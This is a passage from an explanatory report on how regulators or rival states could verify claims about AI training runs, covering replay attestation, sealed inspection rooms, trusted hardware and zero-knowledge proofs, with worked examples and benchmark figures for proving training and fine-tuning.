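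The overhead of the checks will affect whether anyone agrees to them. Shavit expected developers to accept 1% much more easily than 20%.

### Training Witnesses: checking as the run goes along

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the replay into the training run. For every update, their system records a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after. To make the weight fingerprint, or sketch, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random numbers to condense them into far fewer values, then hashes the result. A developer could in theory alter the weights without changing the sketch, but only by altering many of them, which makes the change easier to catch with spot checks.

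Each record includes a hash of the one before, so that nobody can remove or replace a record, and the system signs each one with a single-use key. The system then uses a random number computed from the record to choose whether to re-run that update immediately. It re-runs about 1% of updates, and the developer cannot tell which ones until after committing to the result. A developer who falsified 300 updates would therefore have about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsified a single update would have a 99% chance.

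The system adds fairly little overhead because it does not have to store a full checkpoint for every step. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and 1.11 times as much memory. This was a favourable case, because the chips spend part of their time exchanging data and the system can do its own copying meanwhile. The model was also about 800 times smaller than DeepSeek's. Even so, Liu and Sharma describe the system as the first to attest the training of billion-weight language models with practical overhead.

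The weak point is the attestor, a small program that signs the records of the replay and runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. That may be reasonable for academic papers, their main concern, but it is risky for a state that controls the machines and can spend years studying the program. They suggest running the attestor inside a zero-knowledge proof system for stronger protection, but their speed figures are for the scrambled version.

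The system also protects less information than a sealed room would. To check the record, a verifier needs the starting state and the final weights. The record contains fingerprints of short passages of the training text, so anyone can check whether a particular passage was in the dataset. This would help authors, but also competitors trying to guess a company's sources.

### One cycle through MIRI's design

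Cankaya's design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assumes that two rival states do not trust each other's chips at all. He notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his design, each side instead uses its own computers, and the two sides' computers check each other. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres.

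His worked example follows a single request to a finished model. A stretch of training would go through the same stages:

1. **Recording.** A network tap copies the data passing in and out of a group of servers. The tap is a fixed circuit that cannot run new programs. It hashes the data in chunks without interpreting them and sends out only the hashes.
2. **Checking the tap.** A splitter gives both sides the same stream of hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not smuggling out anything else. The developer's equipment also receives the light signal and sends it out afresh, which removes any message hidden in its timing or wavelength, and the verifier's equipment checks that the hashes are unchanged.
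3. **Storing.** The developer keeps the original data, or the means to regenerate them exactly, along with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. **Challenge.** Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the sealed room over a link that carries signals only one way.
5. **Replay.** The developer loads the matching data. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers, which the developer, the verifier and a third party have each supplied. Every set checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it complied with the agreed rules.
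6. **Verdict.** The sets compare their answers, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If they found no problem, the output might be only the list of hashes that the verifier asked about. If they found a violation, it would identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

A fast AI chip is so complicated that even its owner can't be sure nobody has tampered with it. Each set of computers therefore includes a small, simple machine that gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the result the developer claimed, so that a corrupted chip could not simply copy it.

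Training makes the recording stage harder. The chips in a training run constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample its much faster internal links. Cankaya imagines that the room could be as small as three server racks, which would be enough to replay small pieces of work but not 15,000 full training steps of a model like DeepSeek's.

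He calls the sealed room "plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs "plan B", with proofs replacing the room if they mature. Proofs would be better for secrecy, because no computer under the verifier's control would handle the developer's data. But producing a proof still takes far more computing than repeating the work, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Most existing proof systems for AI also require the model's architecture to be public. Ordinary computers in a sealed room can run any program, including an AI model that reads the records and judges whether someone broke a rule that is hard to express in code. Switching plans later would be possible, because both could use the same taps and random sampling.

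Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the hardware it monitors costs, and to be installable in existing data centres within weeks or months. Engineers still have to find out whether taps work reliably on the fastest links.

### What the room may leak

A verifier could exploit even the room's tiny output to learn a secret. Suppose the verifier's computers contain a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer whenever a certain binary digit of the secret is 1. The sets would then disagree and the room would withhold its verdict, so the verifier would learn one bit. If the verifier already knows the order of magnitude of the number of active weights, that number has 90 possible values to two significant figures. Seven bits are enough to distinguish them, so seven challenges could reveal the number to that precision.

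Cankaya would set a limit on such faults and investigate when a machine exceeded it. The limit would have to be very low, because the verifier's machine could send all seven bits with a single fault by choosing which one of 128 challenges to spoil. Wiping the machine's memory between challenges would not stop this if the verifier could hide a counter in the challenges.

Radio waves, sound and the power supply can also carry signals out of a room. This room exposes secrets to programmable machines that a rival supplied, so it needs stricter shielding than the data centre around it. Its small size helps, because guards can watch a few racks more closely than a building. But if every data centre has such a room, the shielding could fail in many places, and sharing a few rooms instead would mean moving sensitive data between sites.

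The verifier's worry is that a mismatch may not prove cheating. A false record, a software fault and a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory can all cause one. An agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they excused every one, a cheat could blame the equipment. The two sides would need to measure how often honest replays fail to match, and agree in advance how much more the developer must reveal after each mismatch.

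### Protected chips instead of a room

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that hides its data even from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the program running there and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, producing a statement called an attestation. A remote verifier can check the signature and learn that a particular program produced a particular result, without seeing the data. The program could replay part of a training run, or the developer could carry out the original run in protected mode. Nvidia has sold AI chips with such a mode since the H100, so this approach needs much less new equipment than a sealed room.

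The main objection is that the developer owns the chips and can take them apart. As Shavit notes, hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel machines with up-to-date software, and someone with such a key can forge attestations.

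Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's keys. If Nvidia's signing keys leaked, or the US government compelled the company to sign a false statement, a verifier in Beijing could not tell a false attestation from a real one. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own. The objection is weaker for a domestic regulator, because a company that physically opened its chips to deceive its own government would risk prosecution, and inspectors could look for the damage.

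A proposed design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could stop a violation, whereas replay can only expose one afterwards. A separate security processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside a casing that shows signs of tampering or disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor would have access to the chip's instructions and data, so it could record a training run, check a claim about it or block it from continuing past an agreed amount of computing without a licence. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could update the rules later by jointly signing new software.

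Manufacturers would first have to design and test the processors and build them into new chips, and AI hardware takes years to get from design to data centre. Older chips without the processors would remain in use. The two sides would also have to trust the factory. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

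## How does a zero-knowledge proof work, and what could it say about a training run?

In a replay, the developer's files pass through equipment that someone else supplied, so protecting them depends on a sealed room or a trustworthy chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer keeps its files on its own computers, uses them to compute a file called a proof, and sends only that file to the verifier. The verifier then runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof. The verifier does not need to trust the developer's machines or staff, because a developer making a false claim could not, in practice, produce a proof that the program would accept.

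### A proof with marbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explain a zero-knowledge proof with marbles. A prover has two small bags and wants to convince a verifier that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number.

1. The prover prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, it picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
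2. The verifier chooses nine of the pairs and counts the marbles, to check that the buckets in each pair match.
3. The prover empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. The verifier counts the marbles in those two buckets and accepts the claim if the numbers are equal.

Suppose each bag holds 7 marbles and the last two buckets started with 4,812 each. After one bag is emptied into each bucket, the verifier counts 4,819 in both. The bags must hold the same number of marbles, but the verifier never saw the starting number and so cannot work out that each bag holds 7.

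If the bags held 7 and 5 marbles, the prover could cheat by preparing one pair of buckets with 4,812 and 4,814 marbles, so that both ended up with 4,819. The trick works only if the verifier leaves that pair uncounted, a one-in-ten chance. If they repeat the game six times with fresh buckets, the chance of fooling the verifier every time falls to one in a million.

The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true claim if both sides follow the rules. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, known probability, whatever the prover tries. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

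The last property is the hardest to define, because "learning nothing" is vague. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives a precise definition, under which the verifier learns nothing if it could have produced everything it saw without the prover's help. In the marble game it nearly could, by picking a large random number and writing it down twice, which would look just like the two bucket counts. The definition also covers a verifier that breaks the rules to trick the prover into revealing something.

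The marble method can reveal a little about the bag's contents. If the prover's random number could be anything from 0 to 9,999 and the final count was 3, the verifier would know that the bag held at most 3 marbles. Choosing the random number from a larger range makes this rarer. Digital proofs prevent it completely by using arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that every total is equally likely whatever the bag holds.

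Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that if secure encryption exists, there is a zero-knowledge proof for every claim that a computer could check quickly when given the right secret information. Claims about training are of this kind, because anyone with the data, the weights and the settings could check them by repeating the run. The theorem doesn't make the proofs practical, however. According to Thaler's (2023) textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a straightforward implementation of the early theory would have taken trillions of years even for very short computations. The computation needed has fallen enormously in the past decade or so.

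### The same idea applied to nuclear warheads

Glaser and colleagues devised the marble game to explain a way of inspecting nuclear warheads. Earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on destroying missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because measuring a warhead well enough to identify it could reveal its design. The three researchers proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead that inspectors have reason to believe is real, for example because they picked it at random from deployed missiles.

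A beam of neutrons passing through a warhead leaves an image on detectors behind it, much like an X-ray. Before the inspection, the host country privately exposes the detectors to the negative of the reference warhead's image. When the inspection adds the real image, every detector should reach the total it would have reached with nothing in the beam. The inspector sees a blank picture with random noise.

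A host with a fake warhead could prepare a false negative to match it. But the inspector randomly chooses which prepared detectors go behind the real reference warhead and which go behind the other one. The false negative therefore has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it would produce an image that reveals the cheating. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

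*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) relied on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested the protocol with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Their seven detectors formed visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. When the two sets of cubes matched, the counts varied randomly around the expected total of about 1,200. Swapping the cubes from left to right, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced a clear difference. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium produced a weaker signal, of a size that chance alone would give about 1.3% of the time. The team tested only one angle and one neutron energy.

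Philippe and colleagues also point out that the secrecy holds only if the host is honest. If the host cheats, the picture is no longer blank and may reveal part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a related method that hides the warhead behind a filter whose thickness inspectors don't know. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a test in which inspectors could infer at most the combined mass and composition of the object and the filter. The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because this gives inspectors an upper limit for the object, but a thick enough filter makes the limit useless. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, used the approach to tell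 highly enriched uranium plates from depleted ones. They replaced the digital electronics with about 500 simple components, each large enough for inspectors to X-ray. They have not yet worked out how inspectors would authenticate the detector, the cabling or the neutron source.

Warhead inspectors need special equipment because they must turn a physical object into numbers without seeing the numbers. A training run already consists of numbers, so the prover can do everything in software, though the quantity of numbers makes this difficult.

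### Why checking can cost less than redoing the work

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To find each entry of the product, a computer takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer with about 300 million multiplications.

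The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and multiplies the matrices by that list instead of by each other. Take a small example, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks r = (2, 1) and calculates:

Br = (5×2 + 6×1, 7×2 + 8×1) = (16, 22)

A(Br) = (1×16 + 2×22, 3×16 + 4×22) = (60, 136)

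Cr = (19×2 + 22×1, 43×2 + 50×1) = (60, 136)

The last two results agree, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (60, 137) and the verifier would have rejected the answer.

An unlucky choice of r can miss an error. With r = (2, 0), the verifier would have ignored the second column, where the 51 was. But if each number in r is equally likely to be any of p values, a wrong answer has at most a 1/p chance of passing. With p around 2^61, that chance is less than one in 10^18.

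The prover must commit to its answer before it learns r. A prover who knew that r would be (2, 1) could claim that the second row of C was (42, 52), which is wrong but also gives 136. The same rule applies to replay.

### Interactive, non-interactive and succinct proofs

In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random choices during the proof, whereas in a non-interactive proof the prover sends one file and needs no reply. The usual way to remove the interaction is to calculate r by hashing the public claim and the prover's commitments, so that altering C would change the hash and therefore r. However, the prover could privately try false answers until the hash gave an r that let one pass, so the chance of success per attempt has to be so small that nobody could make enough attempts.

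Non-interactive proofs suit oversight because a developer can send the same file to several regulators, and an auditor can check it again years later. They are worse for secrecy, because anyone who steals the file can rely on it too. Nobody would have reason to trust a stolen record of an interactive proof, since the developer and the regulator could have agreed on the random choices beforehand.

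A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation it covers and much quicker to check. Cryptographers call a proof that is zero-knowledge, succinct and non-interactive a zk-SNARK, where "ARK" stands for "argument of knowledge". Thaler explains that an argument, unlike a proof in the strict sense, is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing arguments for false statements exist, but finding one should take more computing power than anyone has. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have the secret information. A regulator who sees the hash of a dataset needs to know that the developer holds a suitable dataset with that hash, not just that one exists.

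A proof can be short without hiding anything. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency business often use "ZK" for such proofs. An official who is offered a "ZK" system should ask which secrets, if any, it hides.

Some proof systems also need public parameters made from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes parameters that more than 75 parties generated together, which are safe if even one party was honest. Two rival states could both contribute, so neither would have to trust the other. Other proof systems don't use secret numbers in their setup.

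### How a proof hides the secrets

Freivalds' test does not by itself keep the matrices secret. The verifier in the example held all three, and in a training run one would contain weights and another would contain values calculated from the data. Showing the verifier only the results of multiplying by r could still reveal the matrices' entries. From Cr with r = (2, 1), the verifier learns that twice the first number in the top row of C plus the second is 60. If it then asked for the result with r = (1, 1), it would learn that the two numbers add up to 41, and could subtract to find that the first is 19.

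To hide the matrices, the prover commits to them and does the test on the commitments. Some types of commitment allow anyone to subtract one from another without opening either. The verifier can therefore compute a commitment to the difference between A(Br) and Cr, and the prover opens only that commitment. If it contains only zeros, the two results are equal, and the verifier has not seen the 60 or the 136.

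When the prover has to send values calculated from the secrets, it first adds random numbers to them, as the host does with the detectors in the warhead protocol. Thaler treats this hiding as an "add on" to a proof system that is already sound and efficient.

### Turning a training step into equations

These proofs use a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work without rounding. The simplest kind uses the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. If p is 17, 9 + 12 = 4. Real systems use much larger primes.

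The prover writes the computation as a long list of equations in the field, such as "this number times that one equals this third one". The public numbers in the equations form the statement, and the secret ones form the witness. The witness includes the weights, the data and every intermediate result, so it is far larger than the model. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the witness as explaining why the statement is true. To prove a claim about a model it has already committed to, the developer includes the commitment in the statement and adds equations that hold only if the witness matches the commitment.

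Matrix multiplication fits this form well, but other parts of training don't. AI chips calculate in floating point, which stores a number as a few digits and an exponent, such as 1.04 × 10^3. To add two such numbers, the chip lines up the exponents, adds the digits, rounds the result and adjusts the exponent. The chip's circuits do this in one step, but a prover needs many equations to describe it.

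Developers of proof systems usually switch to fixed point, in which every number is a whole number of small units. With units of a thousandth, a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10 and a gradient of 0.27 becomes 270. Their product is 2,700 millionths, which the prover must divide by 1,000 to get back to thousandths. Division in a field gives useless answers here: with p = 17, 4 divided by 3 is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 4. So the prover supplies the quotient and the remainder itself, and shows that they satisfy an equation:

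2,700 = 2 × 1,000 + 700

Rounding down like this changes the weight by 0.002 instead of the exact 0.0027. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a different equation that rounds to the nearest unit, which would give 0.003. They found that this improved the accuracy of their trained models by up to 11%. Even with this rounding, a gradient of 0.04 would not change the weight. Smaller units would fix this, but in their tests each extra binary digit of precision roughly doubled the proving time.

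Softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, is awkward for the same reason. It raises a constant to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the right answers are one third and two thirds. In thousandths, the two results are 500 and 1,000, and their total is 1,500. Dividing directly and rounding gives 0 and 1. Dividing the total by 1,000 first, and rounding it to 2, gives 250 and 500, or 25% and 50%. Multiplying the results by another 1,000 before dividing fixes the error, giving 333 and 667, but needs larger numbers.

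Activation functions, which a network applies between matrix multiplications, are also hard to handle. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, but a field has no negative numbers. With p = 17, for example, −1 is the same as 16. Provers handle this with lookups. The prover and verifier agree on a table of allowed values, or of every valid input and output of a function, and the prover shows that each value or pair it used is in the table without revealing which entry it is. Lookups can also show that the remainder in a division is smaller than the divisor. The proof takes more computation as the number of lookups and the size of the table increase.

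A proof about fixed-point training does not cover a floating-point run. Unless researchers make proofs about floating-point arithmetic practical, the developer has to train in fixed point or show that the difference is harmless.

### Sumcheck, recursion and virtual machines

Many claims about a network can be restated as claims about the total of a very long list of numbers. Sumcheck lets a verifier check such a total without adding up the list. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the prover correctly claims that the total is 17.

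1. The prover arranges the numbers in two rows, (3, 5) and (2, 7), and commits to them. The rows add up to 8 and 9. The prover sends the formula for the straight line through those two totals, 8 + X, which gives 8 for row 0 and 9 for row 1.
2. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17. It then picks a random number, say 4. The formula gives 12 for an imaginary "row 4".
3. The prover has to show that row 4 really adds up to 12. Extending each column in a straight line, the first goes from 3 to 2 and reaches −1 at row 4, and the second goes from 5 to 7 and reaches 13. The prover sends the line through these two values, −1 + 14Y.
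4. The verifier checks that −1 + 13 = 12 and picks another random number, say 3. The formula gives 41.
5. The prover opens its commitment at the single point in row 4, column 3, and shows that the value there is 41.

A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 8 + 2X. At row 4 this gives 16 instead of 12, so the prover would then have to defend another false total. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random choice from an enormous field is very unlikely to be a point where the false and true lines agree.

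For four numbers this is more work than adding them up, but each round halves the list. Sumcheck handles about a billion numbers in 30 rounds, and the verifier does only a few calculations in each. a16z crypto's *The Sumcheck Protocol* describes it as reducing the whole sum to one evaluation at a random point. The prover still works through all the numbers, which is one reason that proving takes much more computation than checking. The lines also reveal partial totals, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and many provers for large models use sumcheck for that reason.

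Proving a run like DeepSeek's one gradient step at a time would produce about 350,000 proofs. Recursion can combine them into one. Checking a proof is itself a short computation, so the prover can prove that it checked two proofs and that both passed. Joining proofs in pairs this way would leave a single proof after 19 rounds. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, hashes of the training state tie each step's proof to the next, much like the linked records in *Training Witnesses*. Different machines can prove different steps at the same time.

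Someone has to write the equations for each program, and mistakes are easy to make. A missing equation could let a prover get a false claim accepted. A zero-knowledge virtual machine reduces this work. Its designers write the equations once, for a simple imaginary processor, and developers then compile ordinary programs to run on it. The proof shows that the processor ran a program with a certain hash and got a certain output. Overseers can read the program in a familiar language and change a rule without asking cryptographers to design new equations. Proving this way is slower, because the prover has to account for every instruction the processor runs, including those that only move data around. Equations written specifically for matrix multiplication avoid most of that extra work.

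### Four claims about a training run

In the table below, D is the training data, θ is the finished weights and Com() is a commitment. Every proof would also show that the secret items match the public commitments.

| Claim | Public part (statement) | Secret part (witness) | What the prover proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute stayed below a limit | Limit L; rule for counting FLOP; Com(R) | R, the record of the run's K steps | FLOP(step 1) + … + FLOP(step K) < L |
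| These weights came from this procedure on this data | Procedure P; Com(D), Com(J), Com(θ) | D; θ; J, the random numbers used in training | θ = P(D, J) |
| No flagged file was in the data | Com(D); list G of flagged files | D | No file in D equals any file in G |
| The model scored below a danger threshold | Com(θ); questions S; scoring rule; threshold t | θ; the model's answers; its score v | v = score(θ, S) and v < t |

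The arithmetic in a claim about total compute is simple. Using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active weight per token, DeepSeek could prove that 6 × N × T was below 10^25, where N is the number of active weights and T the number of tokens, without revealing N or T. The prover has to rule out wrap-around, because a total just larger than the prime would look like a small number. A total near 10^25 takes up 84 binary digits, and some newer proof systems use fields of only 31 to 64 digits, so they would have to split the figure into pieces.

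Tying those numbers to a real run is much harder. A developer could commit to an invented record and correctly prove that the invented steps add up to less than the limit. Enforcing the limit would still depend on self-reporting, a problem that *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) sets out to solve. To avoid that problem, a compute proof would have to show that the recorded steps produced the committed weights, starting from random ones. A related funding proposal, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, describes the most likely failure as finding only secure methods that need too much computation, or methods that need less but that an attacker can defeat.

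**Training procedure.** Researchers call a proof of the second claim a zero-knowledge proof of training. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines it almost as the table does, and *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the same form to decision trees, a simpler kind of model. In the version by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to every training example, uses a public source of random numbers to fix the order of the data, and then proves the prediction, the gradients and the change to the weights at each gradient step.

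The standard definition makes the training procedure public, including settings such as the learning rate, which are part of the recipe that a developer most wants to protect. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method also reveals the architecture. In principle, a developer could keep the settings secret and prove only that they fell within an agreed range, but a regulator would then know less about what it had approved. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) found that many published methods for proving training let the verifier see both the data and the model.

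A developer can prove that a flagged file is absent from a dataset without comparing it with every file there. The developer calculates a hash of each file in the dataset, sorts the hashes and commits to the sorted list. Suppose the flagged file's hash is 250, and the list includes 204 and then 377. The developer proves that 204 and 377 are next to each other, which shows that 250 is not in the list. The developer does this inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees 204 or 377. Because the comparison uses hashes, the proof rules out only exact copies of the flagged file.

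The data in this claim must be the data the model learned from, so the second and third claims must use the same Com(D). The timing of the commitment also matters. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explores how a model's owner, accused of training on a certain item, could answer with a plausible training log for a dataset that leaves the item out. Such a log raises doubt about the accusation but does not show which dataset the owner used. An overseer would therefore want the developer to commit to the data before training, and to prove exact arithmetic instead of a close match.

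The list of flagged files may be sensitive too, especially if it covers weapons research, but the developer needs the list, or at least its hashes, to make the proof. A separate technique, private set intersection, lets two parties compare lists without showing them to each other.

**Danger threshold.** The fourth claim is about the model's test score rather than the training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for such claims. The auditor first fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The auditor chooses the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer proves what score the committed model achieved.

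In this version, the verifier learns the score. A developer could hide the score by proving only that it was below the threshold, using the same kind of range check as the compute claim. Multiple-choice questions suit the method because a short program can mark them, whereas a program cannot easily judge whether a long answer about a pathogen is dangerous. The developer also learns the questions and could train its next model to fail them, so the auditor needs a new set each time.

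The computation this proof requires does not depend on how long the model trained, because the prover recomputes only the model's answers to the questions. For a large model, it requires the least computation of the four. It gives the auditor no evidence about the data, the procedure or the compute used in training.

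## What has been proved so far about the training of real models?

Researchers have built and timed proofs that weights came from a stated training procedure, that a dataset overlaps with someone's private records, and that a finished model reached a certain test score. None of these researchers tried to prove a run's total compute. All the models were much smaller than today's largest, and the experiments on models with billions of weights covered only light fine-tuning or a single short test.

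### Simple models and image classifiers

The first practical proofs of training were for logistic regression, a simple method that estimates the chance of a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. Policharla did this work in 2023 with Sanjam Garg and five other researchers, and describes it in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2024).

Policharla uses health insurance as an example. American law lets insurers consider only a few factors when setting premiums, including age, location and tobacco use. Removing all other factors from the training data isn't enough, because household income, number of dependents, age and location often predict a person's gender and race well. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole training process, but most auditors are businesses paid by the company they audit. With zero-knowledge proofs, a company could show that its dataset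 has certain statistical properties, that it trained the model on that dataset, and that customers' answers came from that model.

Proving the training of a model on a 4-gigabyte dataset took about 4,000 times as much work as the training itself, and the proof was a little under a tenth the size of the data. Liang and colleagues later re-ran the software on their own server for a model with about 1,000 weights. Making the commitments took about an hour, and producing a 350-megabyte proof took another ten minutes. Checking the proof took 30 seconds.

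Training is harder to prove for neural networks, partly because of their activation functions. A system called zkDL uses a special method for ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and arranges the equations so that it can prove many layers in parallel. It can prove one training step of a 16-layer network in less than a minute, and the proof is under 20 kilobytes.

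*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each gradient step and uses recursion to combine these proofs into a single proof of all the training so far. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps to run, and the verifier's work doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. In the published version, proving a step takes about 15 minutes, and the verifier checks the 1.6-megabyte proof in 0.13 seconds. One pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps, or about a month of proving.

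With ZkAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a developer first produces a proof of training, then uses it to answer an auditor's questions about the committed data or weights, such as whether a certain item was in the data or whether the model treats two groups differently. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit's proving time for MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, as 328 seconds per training step. The proof is 9 kilobytes and takes 6 milliseconds to check. Because every audit depends on the training proof, auditing a longer run takes more computation.

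Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that this is inherent in proving every step, because the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Recursion shortens the final proof but doesn't reduce the number of steps the developer has to prove.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), makes this much easier to prove. The developer freezes the original weights and adds two small matrices, A and B, alongside a large matrix W. The layer then computes:

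output = (W + BA) × input

Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than W. The prover still has to show that it used the frozen weights correctly in the predictions and gradients, but it can commit to those weights once and reuse the commitment at every step.

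Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single steps of this kind in *zkLoRA*, with a system they later renamed VeriLoRA. They tested it on six open models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each proof covered one step on one training example, including the prediction, the gradients and the change to the small matrices.

For the slowest model, OPT-13B, proving took 249 seconds, not counting the 554 seconds the prover spent committing to intermediate values, so the whole step took more than 13 minutes. The commitments came to 233 megabytes, and the verifier needed less than four seconds.

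VeriLoRA hides the frozen weights, the small matrices, the training example and every intermediate value. A longer run would need a separate set of proofs for each step, so the verifier's work would grow with the number of steps.

Xia and colleagues, whose team includes one of VeriLoRA's creators, timed the system again with inputs of different lengths. For a model with 13 billion weights, one step took 45 seconds with 64 tokens and 327 seconds with 2,048 tokens, including the new commitments that each step requires. Checking took between 13 and 47 seconds, much longer than in the first paper.

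For a model with 7 billion weights, they also found that proving one training step on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as running the step. At that rate, 10,000 steps that take about four minutes to run would take 29 days to prove on the same chip. Liu and Sharma's replays slowed training by less than a fifth, but they give weaker assurance.

VeriLoRA shows that some hidden example produced the update, but not that the example came from an approved dataset. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds that link. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the dataset, a hash of the starting model, and a hash of a list of settings. The list includes the learning-rate schedule, the rank and position of the small matrices, and the rules for choosing data. Each entry in the tree also records the example's source and licence.

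At each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the tree and that the update followed the listed settings. The developer can choose the batches using a public random seed, so anyone can recompute the choice, or keep the choice hidden, which adds about 6% to the proving time.

The prover took about 17 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31 seconds at rank 16, using two to four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At rank 8, producing 10,000 step proofs one after another would take about 47 hours. Combining 10,000 step proofs into one took just under nine minutes on four chips. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in less than a fifth of a second.

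The researchers also tried to cheat their own system by secretly changing the learning rate partway through training, and the proof failed. The approximations needed for the proofs raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

These are by far the best figures for fine-tuning, but they are hard to judge because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* doesn't name the model or give its size. The training used batches of 64 examples. If each proof covers a full batch, the system handles 64 times as much data per step as VeriLoRA did in Xia's test, in about a fifteenth of the time. That would require a much smaller model, a much better proof system, or both.

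The results also don't carry over directly to pre-training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes proving updates to all of a model's weights as still computationally demanding. In pre-training every weight changes at every step, so the developer could not reuse a commitment to frozen weights.

### Where the proving time goes

Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that the slowest part of a proof depends on both the system and the length of the input.

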